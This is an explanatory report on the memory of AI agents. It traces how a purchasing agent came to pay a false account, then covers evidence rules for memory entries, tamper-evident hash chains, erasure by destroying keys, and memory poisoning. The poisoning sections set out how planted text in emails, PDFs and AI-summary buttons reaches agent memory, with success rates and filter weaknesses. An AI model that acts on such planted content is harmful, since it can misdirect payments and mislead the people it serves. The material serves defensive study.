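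Suppose the note "Ms Rossi confirmed the new bank details" came from a chat in which Paolo wrote, "I think Ms Rossi may have confirmed this." The agent's software dropped his doubt. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, and a simple store that kept every message word for word. Both products turned every tentative remark in the test into a confident statement, while the simple store never did.

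This can cause harm even if the original remark was true. Kwon wrote sessions in which someone mentioned that Alice was an administrator. Alice later lost that status, but the change was never entered into the memory products, which kept the old claim as plain fact. An agent relying on it wrongly granted her access in 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Each figure rests on only 16 requests in an artificial scenario, so the exact percentages mean little. But the stored entry contained no sign, for the agent or anyone reading it later, that the claim was out of date.

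Memory software also leaves things out, which is harder to notice than a mistake. The best method tested in *TRUSTMEM* (2026) omitted facts in 8.08% of memory updates, distorted them in 0.14% and invented them in 0.01%, as judged by a model. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary can lose the exact identifier or date that someone needs later and still score well on tests of overall recall.

Repeated rewriting makes the problem worse. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 puzzles that it could already solve without any memory. The model updated its notes after each puzzle, with the correct solutions available. After ten rounds, it solved only a little over half of them. When it wrote its notes in a single pass, it still solved them all. The experiment measured how useful the notes were, not how accurate,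 but one of the causes the researchers found also matters for evidence. Rewriting can remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. For example, "use the new account once Ms Rossi confirms it" could become "use the new account".

Asking the agent why it paid the wrong account won't settle the question either. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' written reasoning didn't match the computation that produced their answers. An explanation the agent writes in April is best treated as a lead to check against the March records.

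The note about Ms Rossi is therefore poor evidence that she confirmed anything. It is much better evidence of the information the agent had when it paid, provided the company can show the note existed in that form on 3 March.

### Getting an entry into a US trial

A party that wants to use the note at trial has to authenticate it, or show that it is what the party claims. Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is genuine. An administrator could testify about how the store works and how they exported the entry. Rule 902 lets a qualified person certify some electronic records in writing instead of appearing in court. It covers output from a system that produces accurate results and copies of data that someone has verified by digital identification, usually by comparing hashes (short fingerprints of the data).

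The company should be careful about what it asks that person to certify, because "these are the entries in the agent's store on 3 March" is much easier to defend than "these entries are correct". The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, notes that an opponent can still argue that certified information is unreliable. One part of Rule 901 blurs this distinction because its test is whether a system "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines the effects of removing that part.

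#### Hearsay and business records

Hearsay is a statement a person made outside the trial, offered by a party to prove that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it unless an exception applies. The committee thinks the rule probably does not cover an AI system's own output, because the usual remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine software.

But agent memory often repeats what people said. If the purchasing company offers the note to prove that Ms Rossi confirmed the bank details, it is relying on Paolo's statement and on hers. The business-records exception in Rule 803(6) could help only if someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time. The company must also have kept the record in the course of its regular business and must make such records routinely. The opponent can still defeat the exception by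 showing that the source or the method of preparation was untrustworthy.

An agent that takes notes on every purchase meets the requirement that records be made routinely. The other conditions are harder to meet. A merged entry with an old timestamp may not show when the software wrote it. Information from an outsider, such as whoever sent the false invoice, usually falls outside the exception because outsiders have no duty to report accurately to the business. A supplier's lawyer could also use results like Kwon's to argue that the software regularly rewrites doubts as facts.

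Most of these problems disappear if the company offers the note only to explain why the agent paid, because it is then not trying to prove that the note was true. The supplier could introduce Paolo's original chat even more easily, because statements by a company's employees about their work generally don't count as hearsay when an opponent uses them against the company.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, wants to extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) explains that no current rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Bellin argues that the hearsay exceptions would still let courts admit the more trustworthy AI statements. A party offering an agent's own conclusion as true would then need an exception, such as the one for business records. That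 requirement would give companies another reason to document how their agents write memory.

#### Proposed Rule 707

The committee has considered a different solution, draft Rule 707. The rule would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert witness and the output would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The party would have to show that the output helps the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The party would usually need an expert to show this.

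The rule would not cover most agent memory, because a saved fact such as an account number is not an expert opinion. If the agent had noted that an invoice was "probably forged, judging by its formatting", and the company offered that note to prove forgery, the rule might apply. Judges following the draft commentary would then look at what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A company that saved only the agent's latest memory would do badly on all of these.

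Rule 707 is a long way from taking effect. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a first version, with the Justice Department dissenting, and took public comments until February 2026. Many commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to advance it, leaving any version more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium planned for October on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. For the next few years, judges will almost certainly have to handle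 agent memory under the existing rules.

The committee also has a working draft, Rule 901(c), on evidence fabricated with generative AI. A party alleging fabrication would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The other party would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that the committee sees no urgent need for the rule, since only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced such a challenge.

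An agent's memory entry is authentic if the agent stored it at the time claimed, even though an AI wrote the text. But an employee could ask a model in April to write convincing memory entries dated March, so a company needs records that can rule this out.

### Rebuilding what the agent had on 3 March

To reconstruct the payment, the company needs three kinds of record from the time.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
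|---|---|---|
| Event log of writes and reads | When the agent stored an item, and which items it retrieved before paying | The wording, if the log contains only item numbers |
| Saved versions of each item | The exact wording at each moment | Whether the agent retrieved it |
| Copy of the assembled prompt | Everything the application sent to the model, in order | Where each statement came from |

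Suppose item 17 in the agent's memory holds the supplier's account number. Version 1, from January, has the true number. Version 2, from the morning of 3 March, has the false one, and version 3, from April, has the true one again. An investigator would work backwards from the payment:

1. Find the payment in the event log, along with the model's response that ordered it.
2. Find the memory reads that came before that response. The log shows that the agent retrieved item 17, version 2.
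3. Open version 2 and read the text.
4. Compare it with the saved prompt to confirm that the text reached the model.

The last step matters because the application may shorten or drop retrieved items to fit the context. If the company has no log of reads, it can still replay the writes in order up to the time of the payment. This reconstructs the whole store as it stood then, but does not show what the model received from it.

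In *From Rights to Runtime*, Navaie recommends recording the tool, the data fields exchanged, the purpose and the outcome at every step. Timestamps and links between dependent steps would then let investigators reconstruct events without special forensic work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes also storing, with each memory, the version of its source, the time the agent observed it, how uncertain the information was, and which conclusions depend on it. In the note about Ms Rossi, the uncertainty field would have preserved the doubt Paolo expressed with "I think".

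All this takes storage and computing time. Navaie suggests recording only a sample of low-risk events. A company could do that for an agent's restaurant suggestions, but it should log every payment.

#### Testing whether the entry mattered

The saved prompt shows that the false number was available to the agent, and the company can also use it to test whether the number caused the payment. Using a dummy payment system, it can run the same model many times on the original prompt, then many times with item 17 removed or reworded. If the agent pays the false account in nearly every run with item 17 and never without it, item 17 probably caused the payment.

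Kwon made this kind of comparison in experiments. When the memory contained the false statement "Alice's clearance is admin", five models gave her unauthorised access in 81% of requests. Changing the statement to "Alice is *probably* an admin" cut the rate to zero for two models and to between 24% and 40% for the other three. Adding a forged official source to the confident statement made no difference. The purchasing company could similarly test whether a note marked "unconfirmed" would have stopped the payment.

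The comparison works only while the provider still offers the same model version. It shows what the model tends to do, not what happened inside it on 3 March. A party would probably also need an expert to present the results at trial.

### How a hash chain reveals a later edit

A log is only as trustworthy as the people who can change it, but a hash chain makes changes detectable. A hash function, such as SHA-256, turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

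In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also depends on the fingerprint before it:

h(n) = H(h(n−1), entry n)

Here H is the hash function, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| n | Entry | h(n−1) | h(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14, wrote item 17, version 2: "account ends 902" | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:31, read item 17, version 2 | 7c1e | b40a |
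| 3 | 09:32, ordered payment to account ending 902 | b40a | e95d |

Suppose a manager changes the first entry in June to "account ends 902, unverified" to make the agent look more careful than it was. Anyone who recalculates h(1) now gets, say, 2f83 instead of 7c1e. If the manager also replaces the stored fingerprint, the second entry's fingerprint no longer matches, because it was calculated from 7c1e. To hide the edit, the manager has to recalculate every fingerprint from there to the end of the log.

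Someone who controls the whole log can do that, so the company has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to someone outside its control, such as an auditor or a timestamping service. If the auditor received e95d on the evening of 3 March, the manager's rewritten chain will not produce that value, so the auditor will detect the change. The fingerprint is safe to share because it reveals nothing useful about the payment.

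This also answers the worry that an employee invented the entire log in April, since the auditor already had its fingerprint in March. But the chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software logged everything. It also can't protect entries written after the auditor received the last fingerprint, so sending fingerprints hourly is safer than sending them monthly.

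### Erasing an entry by destroying its key

A log that nobody can alter seems incompatible with Ms Rossi's right to erasure. Deleting the text of an entry breaks the chain at that point, and an auditor can't tell from the fingerprints whether the deletion was lawful or a cover-up.

One solution is to encrypt each person's entries with a separate key before adding them to the log, and to calculate the fingerprints from the encrypted text:

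c(n) = E(k, entry n)
h(n) = H(h(n−1), c(n))

E is the encryption method and k is the key for the person concerned. Suppose the fourth entry is "Ms Rossi prefers calls before noon", encrypted with her key. When she asks for erasure, the company destroys the key but leaves the encrypted text unchanged, so h(4) and every later fingerprint still match. An auditor can still confirm that the log is unaltered, although nobody can read the fourth entry any more.

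The fingerprints must come from the encrypted text. If they came from the original words, an auditor would need the erased sentence to check the chain. A curious employee could also work out the sentence, because the hours at which someone might prefer calls are few enough to hash a version for each until one matched.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) cover the same problem for blockchains, which are hash chains that many participants copy and extend together. They describe an entry that has lost its meaning but stays in place so that others can verify the rest. Parts of the guidelines do not apply to a chain that a single organisation runs for itself, but the EDPB says their safeguards could still be useful there.

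#### Is the scrambled entry still personal data?

Encrypted personal data is clearly still personal data while the key exists. The EDPB treats it that way, along with the fingerprints made from personal data. Destroying the key makes the encrypted text unintelligible only if nobody has already copied the key, and only until someone breaks the encryption.

The test for erasure is whether anyone could still identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Destroying the key can therefore be enough if the company also removes everything else that could identify her. An unencrypted label such as "contact: Rossi" beside the entry would still identify her. A random number in its place is safer, but the company must then destroy the list that connects numbers to people. Even a precise time can identify someone if an email with the same timestamp survives elsewhere.

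The EDPB doubts that companies will manage this in practice. It advises against putting encrypted or hashed personal data on a blockchain and recommends storing the data separately. If the chain needs a trace of the data, the EDPB prefers one that only proves the data existed.

| What the chain contains | Where the text is | What the company destroys | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted entry | In the chain | The key | Someone may break the encryption years later |
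| Fingerprint made with a secret key or random value | In a separate store | The text and the secret | A short or leaked secret allows guessing |
| Cryptographic commitment | In a separate store | The text and its random opening value | Harder to build correctly |

A commitment is a value that the company calculates from the text and a random number. The company can later prove what the text was by revealing both. If the commitment is "perfectly hiding", the strongest privacy setting, the value alone reveals nothing about the text, even to someone with unlimited computing power. The EDPB considers the remaining commitment useless for recovering or recognising the data once the company has deleted the text and the random number. However, this kind of commitment relies on a hard mathematical problem to prevent forgery, so a future breakthrough could weaken it as evidence.

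For an ordinary company log, keeping the text in a separate store is probably the best choice. The company can then delete the text itself, without the risk that old encrypted copies will become readable if quantum computers break today's encryption. Unlike a public blockchain, a company log can also start a new chain every quarter, and the company can delete each old chain in full when its retention period ends. This limits how long any encryption has to last.

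The legal position could still change. Gornitzky's *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026) reported in August that the EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation were a draft open for comment. Until they are final, the company would be unwise to tell Ms Rossi that an encrypted remnant is anonymous, but it could truthfully say that it has destroyed the only means of reading the remnant.

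#### Copies of the key and names in other entries

Destroying a key doesn't erase the data it protects if a backup still contains a copy of the key. But if a company has no backup of its keys, one disk failure could make its entire log unreadable. It can keep the keys in a small separate system with a few backups that expire quickly. After restoring a backup, it can repeat any key deletions made since that backup. Keys are tiny, so this is much easier than finding every copy of the data they protect.

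Entries that mention several people are harder to erase. If "Paolo asked Ms Rossi about the invoice" is encrypted under Paolo's key, destroying Ms Rossi's key leaves her name readable. Requiring both keys to read the entry would fix that, but then an erasure request from Paolo could make an entry about her unreadable too. A better design gives each entry its own key and keeps an index of the people it mentions. When Ms Rossi asks for erasure, the company looks up her entries, saves a version without her name where it still needs the rest, and destroys the keys to the originals. Provenance links help the company find notes that refer to her indirectly.

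Saved prompts are the worst case, because each one combines information about everyone the agent was dealing with. The application can save a list of each prompt's parts, such as "instructions version 6, item 17 version 2, invoice 881", instead of the full text, and rebuild the prompt when an investigator needs it. Erasing one part then removes it from every prompt that used it, but nobody can rebuild those prompts completely.

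#### What the company can no longer prove

After the company destroys a key, the chain still proves that the entry existed, where it came in the sequence and that nobody has altered it, but not what the entry contained. If the entry falls between the arrival of the false invoice and the payment, the supplier's lawyers will want to know why the company destroyed the key. Destroying a key while a legal hold covers the entry is equivalent to destroying the entry, and the intact chain will show which entry can no longer be read.

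If each entry has its own key, the company can destroy the key to the note about Ms Rossi's preferred hours and give its lawyers the only copy of the key to the note that she confirmed the bank details. The lawyers can then decrypt that note and show that its encrypted form matches the March chain, while the agent can no longer read it. The company's lawyers can also give the supplier's lawyers the whole chain with only the relevant keys, so that the supplier can check the log's integrity without reading about unrelated customers. This is convincing only if the encryption prevents anyone from making a second key that decrypts the same text into a different message, which some common methods do not prevent.

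### What a deletion receipt should contain

A deletion receipt records that the company has erased the data. Navaie proposes that software issue one only after every system holding the data, including summaries, embeddings, caches and outside tools, has confirmed deletion. If one system failed to respond, the software would keep trying. Backups could be deleted later.

For Ms Rossi's request, a useful receipt would list the numbers of the deleted items and destroyed keys, each system that confirmed the deletion and when, the date by which the backups expire, and what the company is keeping for the lawsuit. The company can add the receipt to the hash chain so that an auditor who finds an unreadable entry can match it to a dated request.

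A receipt proves only that the systems reported success, so the company should mark any confirmation that rests on a vendor's word alone.

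## How does planted content get into memory, and what removes it?

A good log can show that the purchasing agent read the false account number on 3 March, but the company would rather have kept that number out of memory. The number is planted content, which is text that an outsider gets into an agent's memory to influence what the agent does later. Security researchers call planting such text memory poisoning.

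### How a stranger's text becomes a trusted note

An agent reads emails, web pages and files from people it has no reason to trust, and its software may save part of what it reads. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four routes into memory. The text may ask the agent to remember something. It may look like the kind of useful information that the agent's standing instructions tell it to save. It may survive when the software summarises a long session to free up space. Or the agent may finish a task that included a step suggested by an outsider, then save the whole procedure for reuse.

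The model receives the user's request, the company's instructions and a stranger's email as one continuous text, and it can't reliably identify where each part came from. Most software then stores whatever the model selects for memory, without checking it further.

When the agent retrieves the entry in a later session, it no longer has the original email in view. An employee holding the invoice might notice an odd sender address, but the agent sees only a short statement among its own notes, next to others that are true.

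An agent can also drop a warning from the source when it saves the content. In an example from *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an attacker puts a payment procedure into a PDF about a new supplier and marks the procedure as valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the procedure without the date, and in July it pays an obsolete account.

The agent can then reinforce the error by recording that it paid the false account successfully, which makes the account number look better established. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents whose memory held both a withdrawn fact and its replacement. The agents acted on the withdrawn fact in 714 of 1,620 runs. If an agent records a decision based on the withdrawn fact, the new entry is not marked as withdrawn.

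### How often it works

In 2024, the AgentPoison attack showed that examples planted in an agent's memory could change its actions, but the attacker needed direct access to that memory. In newer studies, the planted text reaches memory through content that the agent reads in its ordinary work.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested five agent designs running on four models by sending them emails and calendar invitations. Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. Chen and colleagues tested 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory product and model. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems by planting one passage in the result of an agent's first task and then giving the agent a series of ordinary tasks.

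| Study | Planted content stored | Effect in later sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Torres and colleagues | About 98% | The agent acted on it about 60% of the time |
| Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw | 34% | 17% of stored items influenced the agent |
| Dash and colleagues, Hermes | 67% | 65% of stored items influenced the agent |
| Chen and colleagues | 84% | 50% of all cases ended in the specified harm |
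| Yang and colleagues | 61% to 99% | 15% to 46% of runs had at least one affected task |

These figures show that ordinary incoming text can get into many kinds of memory and change what agents do. They measure different things, so they don't show which product is safest. They also don't estimate how often real attacks succeed, because the researchers chose later tasks that the planted content could affect.

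A plausible explanation for the gap between OpenClaw and Hermes is that Hermes saves information more readily and gives the model its stored memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. Features that help an agent remember more also give planted content more chances to be saved and to reach the model later.

Planted content has less effect in a fuller memory. When Yang and colleagues first loaded each store with about 50 harmless conversations, planted content affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none in one system. But the system with the 5.3% rate had at least one affected task in 45% of runs, and one wrong payment can cost a company a lot of money.

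Planted content can also lie dormant across several conversations before it affects an answer. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied such false memories in *Hidden in Memory* and found that assistants stored them in up to 99.8% of attempts with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6.

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added 360 false statements, none containing instructions, to a memory product that his own company develops. They made up only 1.2% of the store, but the share of questions the system answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. This attack is the closest match to the purchasing company's problem, because a false account number doesn't tell the agent to do anything unusual.

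### Planted content outside the laboratory

Businesses already try to plant content in AI memory for marketing. Many websites offer a button that promises an AI summary of the page, and some companies also use it to ask the assistant to remember them as a trusted source or recommend them in future. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 distinct prompts of this kind, from 31 companies, in 60 days of links in email traffic. All were real businesses, including health and financial services, and some used ready-made tools sold as a way to improve their visibility.

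Microsoft's count includes attempts whether or not they succeeded. It says results varied by assistant and over time, and that several behaviours people had reported in Copilot no longer worked. Still, if Paolo clicked such a button on a supplier's website, Copilot might later favour that supplier without his knowing why.

OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, lists "Memory and Context Poisoning" as ASI06 in its top ten risks for AI agents. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, the entry covers false information planted in memory, in searchable document stores or in the text a model is currently using.

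OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by a co-lead of that entry, describes a vulnerability that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A routine software installation in one project could let an attacker's text reach the agent's memory and global settings. The text could then influence other projects, even after a restart. After Cisco reported the problem, Anthropic stopped placing user memories in the system prompt, the instructions that a model treats as especially authoritative. This closed the route Cisco had found, but the post warns that other tools may still give stored memories too much weight.

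### Checking entries before saving them

The most direct defence is to inspect each new entry and reject suspicious ones. Many filters look for prompt injection, meaning text written to instruct the model. Dash and colleagues tested four such filters. The best caught 68% of planted content and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text, while another caught 23% and wrongly flagged 53%. Even the best one caught only 43% of the planted content that read like ordinary information.

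Karunanidhi's filter blocked none of the 360 false statements he tested it on, although it caught 83% of the hidden instructions in a separate test. He argues that no filter can recognise a false statement from its wording alone, so somebody has to compare the statement with another source.

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) had more success in *MemPoison* with a consistency check before saving. They compared defences using 1,227 cases and ten models. Some cases planted a single harmful record. Others split the harmful information across several innocent-looking records, or planted a record that mattered only in a particular situation, such as preparing a monthly report. The table shows how often the planted content changed the agent's answer.

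| Defence | All cases | Single record | Divided among records | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Preferring reliable sources at retrieval | 52% | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Filtering out unusual memories | 43% | 41% | 20% | 54% |
| Consistency check before saving | 20% | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| All three combined | 11% | 4% | 12% | 14% |

The combined defence only slightly reduced accuracy on harmless tasks, from 94.4% to 93.8%. But a consistency check is less useful when facts really change. If the supplier moves to a new bank, its new account number will contradict the old one just as the false number did. The purchasing company should therefore hold any such change until an employee has confirmed it by calling the supplier on a phone number already on file.

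Torres and colleagues had a model score each possible memory on seven points, including its source and whether it contradicted other memories. With three of the four models, this cut the share of planted content that agents stored to 15% on average. With the fourth, the small Llama 3.1 8B, agents still stored 77%. Under a simpler policy, Llama also rejected many legitimate memories. Adding a second check at retrieval reduced the attacks' overall success rate to below 12% with the other models and to 20% with Llama, usually with only a small loss in answer quality. The attacks were not designed to get around these checks, so a determined attacker might do better.

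A refused entry never becomes part of the store's history. The invoice may survive in an archive, but the company won't know that its software rejected the bank details unless it logs refusals.

### Labelling sources by trust

Software can instead save everything with a label showing how far to trust the channel it came through. Karunanidhi's system used such labels to rank memories. Leaving out some smaller terms, each memory's score was

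0.60 × similarity to the question + 0.15 × trust

Memories from inside the company had a trust value of 0.7, and those from untrusted sources had 0. Trust had a weight of 0.15 in the score, so an internal memory gained 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 over an untrusted one. Similarity to the question had a weight of 0.60, so an untrusted memory could overcome this if its similarity was higher by more than 0.105 ÷ 0.60 = 0.175. The false statements used the wording of the likely questions, which made their similarity 0.32 higher, and the trust labels made no measurable difference.

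Karunanidhi then raised the weight on trust to 0.35 and lowered the weight on similarity to 0.45. A false statement now needed a lead of 0.544, and accuracy under attack rose from 30% to 47.5%. But in a test with no attack, where the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the new setting reduced accuracy from 86% to 4%. The purchasing company gets nearly all its account numbers from outside, so this setting could hide the true ones as well. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved material may come from untrusted sources, without excluding them, but has not tested this.

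*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) limits how much a statement can be trusted according to the channel it came through, however convincing its wording. In the test, false statements from a low-trust channel never displaced a fact supported by four trusted observations. However, the researchers assigned the trust levels themselves, and they did not build the tracking needed when an agent summarises untrusted text. Without that tracking, the agent's summary could be mistaken for a trusted internal source.

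A digital signature doesn't solve this problem. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a signature proves which component wrote an entry, not that the entry is true. If an attacker takes over a plug-in that is allowed to write to memory, its false entries will have valid signatures.

Labels help preserve the store's history because they leave each entry in place and record where it came from.

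### Expiry dates

An expiry date stops the agent from using an entry after a set time. In Chen and colleagues' example, it would have prevented the July payment if the software had saved the date with the procedure. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, a security vendor's summary, recommends gradually reducing the influence of unverified entries.

None of these experiments tested expiry dates in isolation, but Yang and colleagues measured how the effect of planted content changed over time. In four memory systems, it affected fewer tasks as more sessions passed. In the fifth, Letta, it still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, probably because Letta always keeps some memories in the model's context. Waiting for planted content to fade is therefore not a reliable way to remove its influence.

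Expiry also has drawbacks. A short limit would remove the supplier's true account number along with the false one, and a long limit would leave time for a wrong payment. An expiry date on the original entry also doesn't remove conclusions that the agent has saved separately. Expired entries stay available to investigators only if the software hides them instead of deleting them.

### Separate stores for users and tasks

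If each user or task has its own store, content planted in one cannot affect the others. Yang and colleagues found that when agents with a shared memory switched between banking, travel, office work and messaging, content aimed at one kind of task also affected other kinds in four of the five systems, though less often than it affected its own. Separate stores would block this spread, but they wouldn't protect the purchasing agent from a false invoice in its own store.

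The boundaries also have to hold. In the Claude Code case, the attacker's text started in one project and reached settings that applied to every project. Messages between agents are another weak point. Gao and colleagues found that planted content changed answers more often when it came from other agents or tools than when a user typed it.

Keeping memory stores separate stops an agent from using what it learned in one task to help with another. But separate stores keep their full history and give an investigator less to search after an attack.

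### Quarantine

Quarantine moves a suspect entry out of the agent's reach without destroying it. This suits doubtful cases, because an employee can restore an entry that turns out to be true.

*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, describes a test with 30 planted entries. The researchers scored each recovery method on how many planted entries it removed, how many useful memories it kept, and whether the planted content came back. Doing nothing and wiping the store both scored zero, and detectors that looked for suspicious text scored 0.036. Using records of where entries came from and restoring earlier versions worked better.

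The hardest entries to clean combined a planted instruction with a true fact from a trusted source. No automatic method could remove the instruction without losing the fact, so the *memorywire* tool quarantines these entries for a person to review. Human review is practical for a few entries but could overwhelm a company whose filter flags thousands.

Good provenance records make it faster to quarantine planted content. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a system that records which agent wrote each memory, how it arrived and every later change. If an administrator discovers that one agent is compromised, they can isolate everything it wrote.

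Quarantine preserves the history of an attack better than the other defences do. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends quarantining an item and recording its connections to other items before deleting anything, so that the repair does not erase evidence of the attack.

### Rolling back to an earlier state

A company can also restore its agent's memory to a time before the attack. If it restores the whole memory to its state on 2 March, the false account number disappears, but so does everything useful that the agent has saved since. If the software keeps earlier versions of each item, the company can restore the supplier's account number alone.

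*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) includes this loss of legitimate changes in its recovery test. The test saves a snapshot, makes one legitimate change, corrupts the agent's files and then restores the snapshot. The paper also compares backups in protected storage with backups in the agent's own user account, because an attack that controls the agent may be able to destroy any backup the agent can reach. The company should keep its backups where the agent has no permission to change them.

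*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* adds that a rollback should cover summaries and other items derived from the planted entry, and that it can repair only items somebody has found. Restoring memory also doesn't reverse the payment. If the restored notes show the invoice as unpaid, the agent might pay it again, so the company has to reconcile the notes with its bank records.

If the software restores the old state by overwriting the current store, it destroys the false entry. Saving the restored text as a new version keeps the false entry in the history, along with a record of when the company made the correction.

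### Purging

Purging deletes suspect entries or the whole store. Microsoft advises users to check their assistant's saved memories, delete entries they don't recognise, and consider resetting its memory if they have clicked on questionable links.

Agents often fail to remove planted content without also losing useful memories. Chen and colleagues asked agents to clean up after attacks that had planted content in memory. The agents removed or neutralised it in 86% of cases, but kept every useful memory that the test required in only 63%, and did both in 56%. The results depended heavily on the software around the memory. With the same memory product, A-MEM, and the same model, GPT-5.5, OpenClaw succeeded in 93% of cases and Hermes in 24%.

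Wiping the whole store avoids having to find each bad entry, but it deletes every useful one too, and copies of the bad entries may survive in backups or other systems. It may also destroy evidence that the company has a duty to preserve.

*Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*, by the research organisation RAND, nevertheless advises companies to disable, encrypt or purge stored memory once they no longer need it, so that AI systems cannot retrieve it. This is meant to prevent the accidental reuse of dangerous queries, the exposure of private or sensitive data, and the use of tool results from earlier sessions. The last reason applies directly to planted content, which often arrives in a tool result such as an email or a web page.

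RAND offers this as security guidance and reports no test of how well it works. Its options also affect the history differently, because an investigator with the key can still read an encrypted entry but not a purged one.

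## Do accountability and protection against planted content conflict?

If the purchasing company deletes the false account number, its agent can't use that number again, but the company may lose the best evidence of why it paid the wrong account. It can avoid most of this problem by keeping a second copy that the agent can't read, though some conflicts remain.

### The case that they conflict

Accountability is a reason to keep everything unchanged. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for authorised people to be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions during and after a task. It asks developers to log inputs, tool calls, outcomes, rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced the agent's decisions.

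*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) argues that keeping such records is a legal duty in regulated finance, and that a firm can breach it even if no security incident occurs. If an agent's action affects a credit decision, the lender must be able to reconstruct the main reasons in a form it can give the customer. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that US agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions effectively shield their decisions from oversight. *Right to History* (2026) argues that individuals need such records too, because they may own their data but be unable to prove what an agent did with it.

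To protect against planted content, it helps to store little, let entries expire early and purge quickly. RAND, for example, advises disabling, encrypting or purging unneeded memory. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents, found that some information still leaked after deletion. It also found that the memories users could see, and the agents' answers to general questions about them, under-reported what was stored by 20% on average. Users can't remove an entry they don't know about, so the audit recommends opt-in memory and limits on collection.

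Some writers also object to retention for reasons unrelated to security. In *10 Reasons Why DOJ’s Foray Into Ephemeral Messaging Is Misguided*, Murphy (2025) attacks US prosecutors' guidance on self-deleting messages as a grab for control over how people communicate at work. The article is about employees' messages, but an agent that reads them may save notes about them.

The company can't satisfy both sides with a single store. If nobody could change that store, the agent would keep getting the false account number from it. Ding and colleagues describe immutability and deletion as "in direct conflict".

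### Two copies with different readers

The company can preserve a copy of the memory for its lawyers and auditors, and clean the live memory that the agent uses. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that an outdated policy can be relevant to an audit even though the agent should no longer follow it. Similarly, an auditor needs to see the false account number even though the agent doesn't.

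Lin and colleagues build this separation into their definition of a correct rollback. Suppose a company restores its agent's memory at time t to an earlier time s. If L(M(s)) is the live memory at the earlier time, the restored live memory should be

P(t)[L(M(s))]

where P(t) applies every erasure and access restriction in force at time t. The audit history does not go back to the earlier time. If the purchasing company restores an old snapshot after deleting Ms Rossi's phone preferences, the supplier's true account number should return but her preferences should not.

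The two sides are also often concerned with different memory stores. RAND aims to stop AI systems from retrieving old memory, while the Singapore Consensus calls for records that authorised people can inspect. A preserved copy can meet both aims. But it doesn't meet RAND's other aim of preventing the exposure of private data, because it still contains that data.

tianpan.co's *Agent Memory Is a Compliance Surface*, a post for software developers, proposes going further and separating the log of decisions from the personal data behind them. The log would record that the agent used item 17 to make a payment. After an erasure request, the company would delete the text of item 17 and keep the log entry. This is enough for routine decisions, but it couldn't explain the wrong payment, because nobody could find out what item 17 said.

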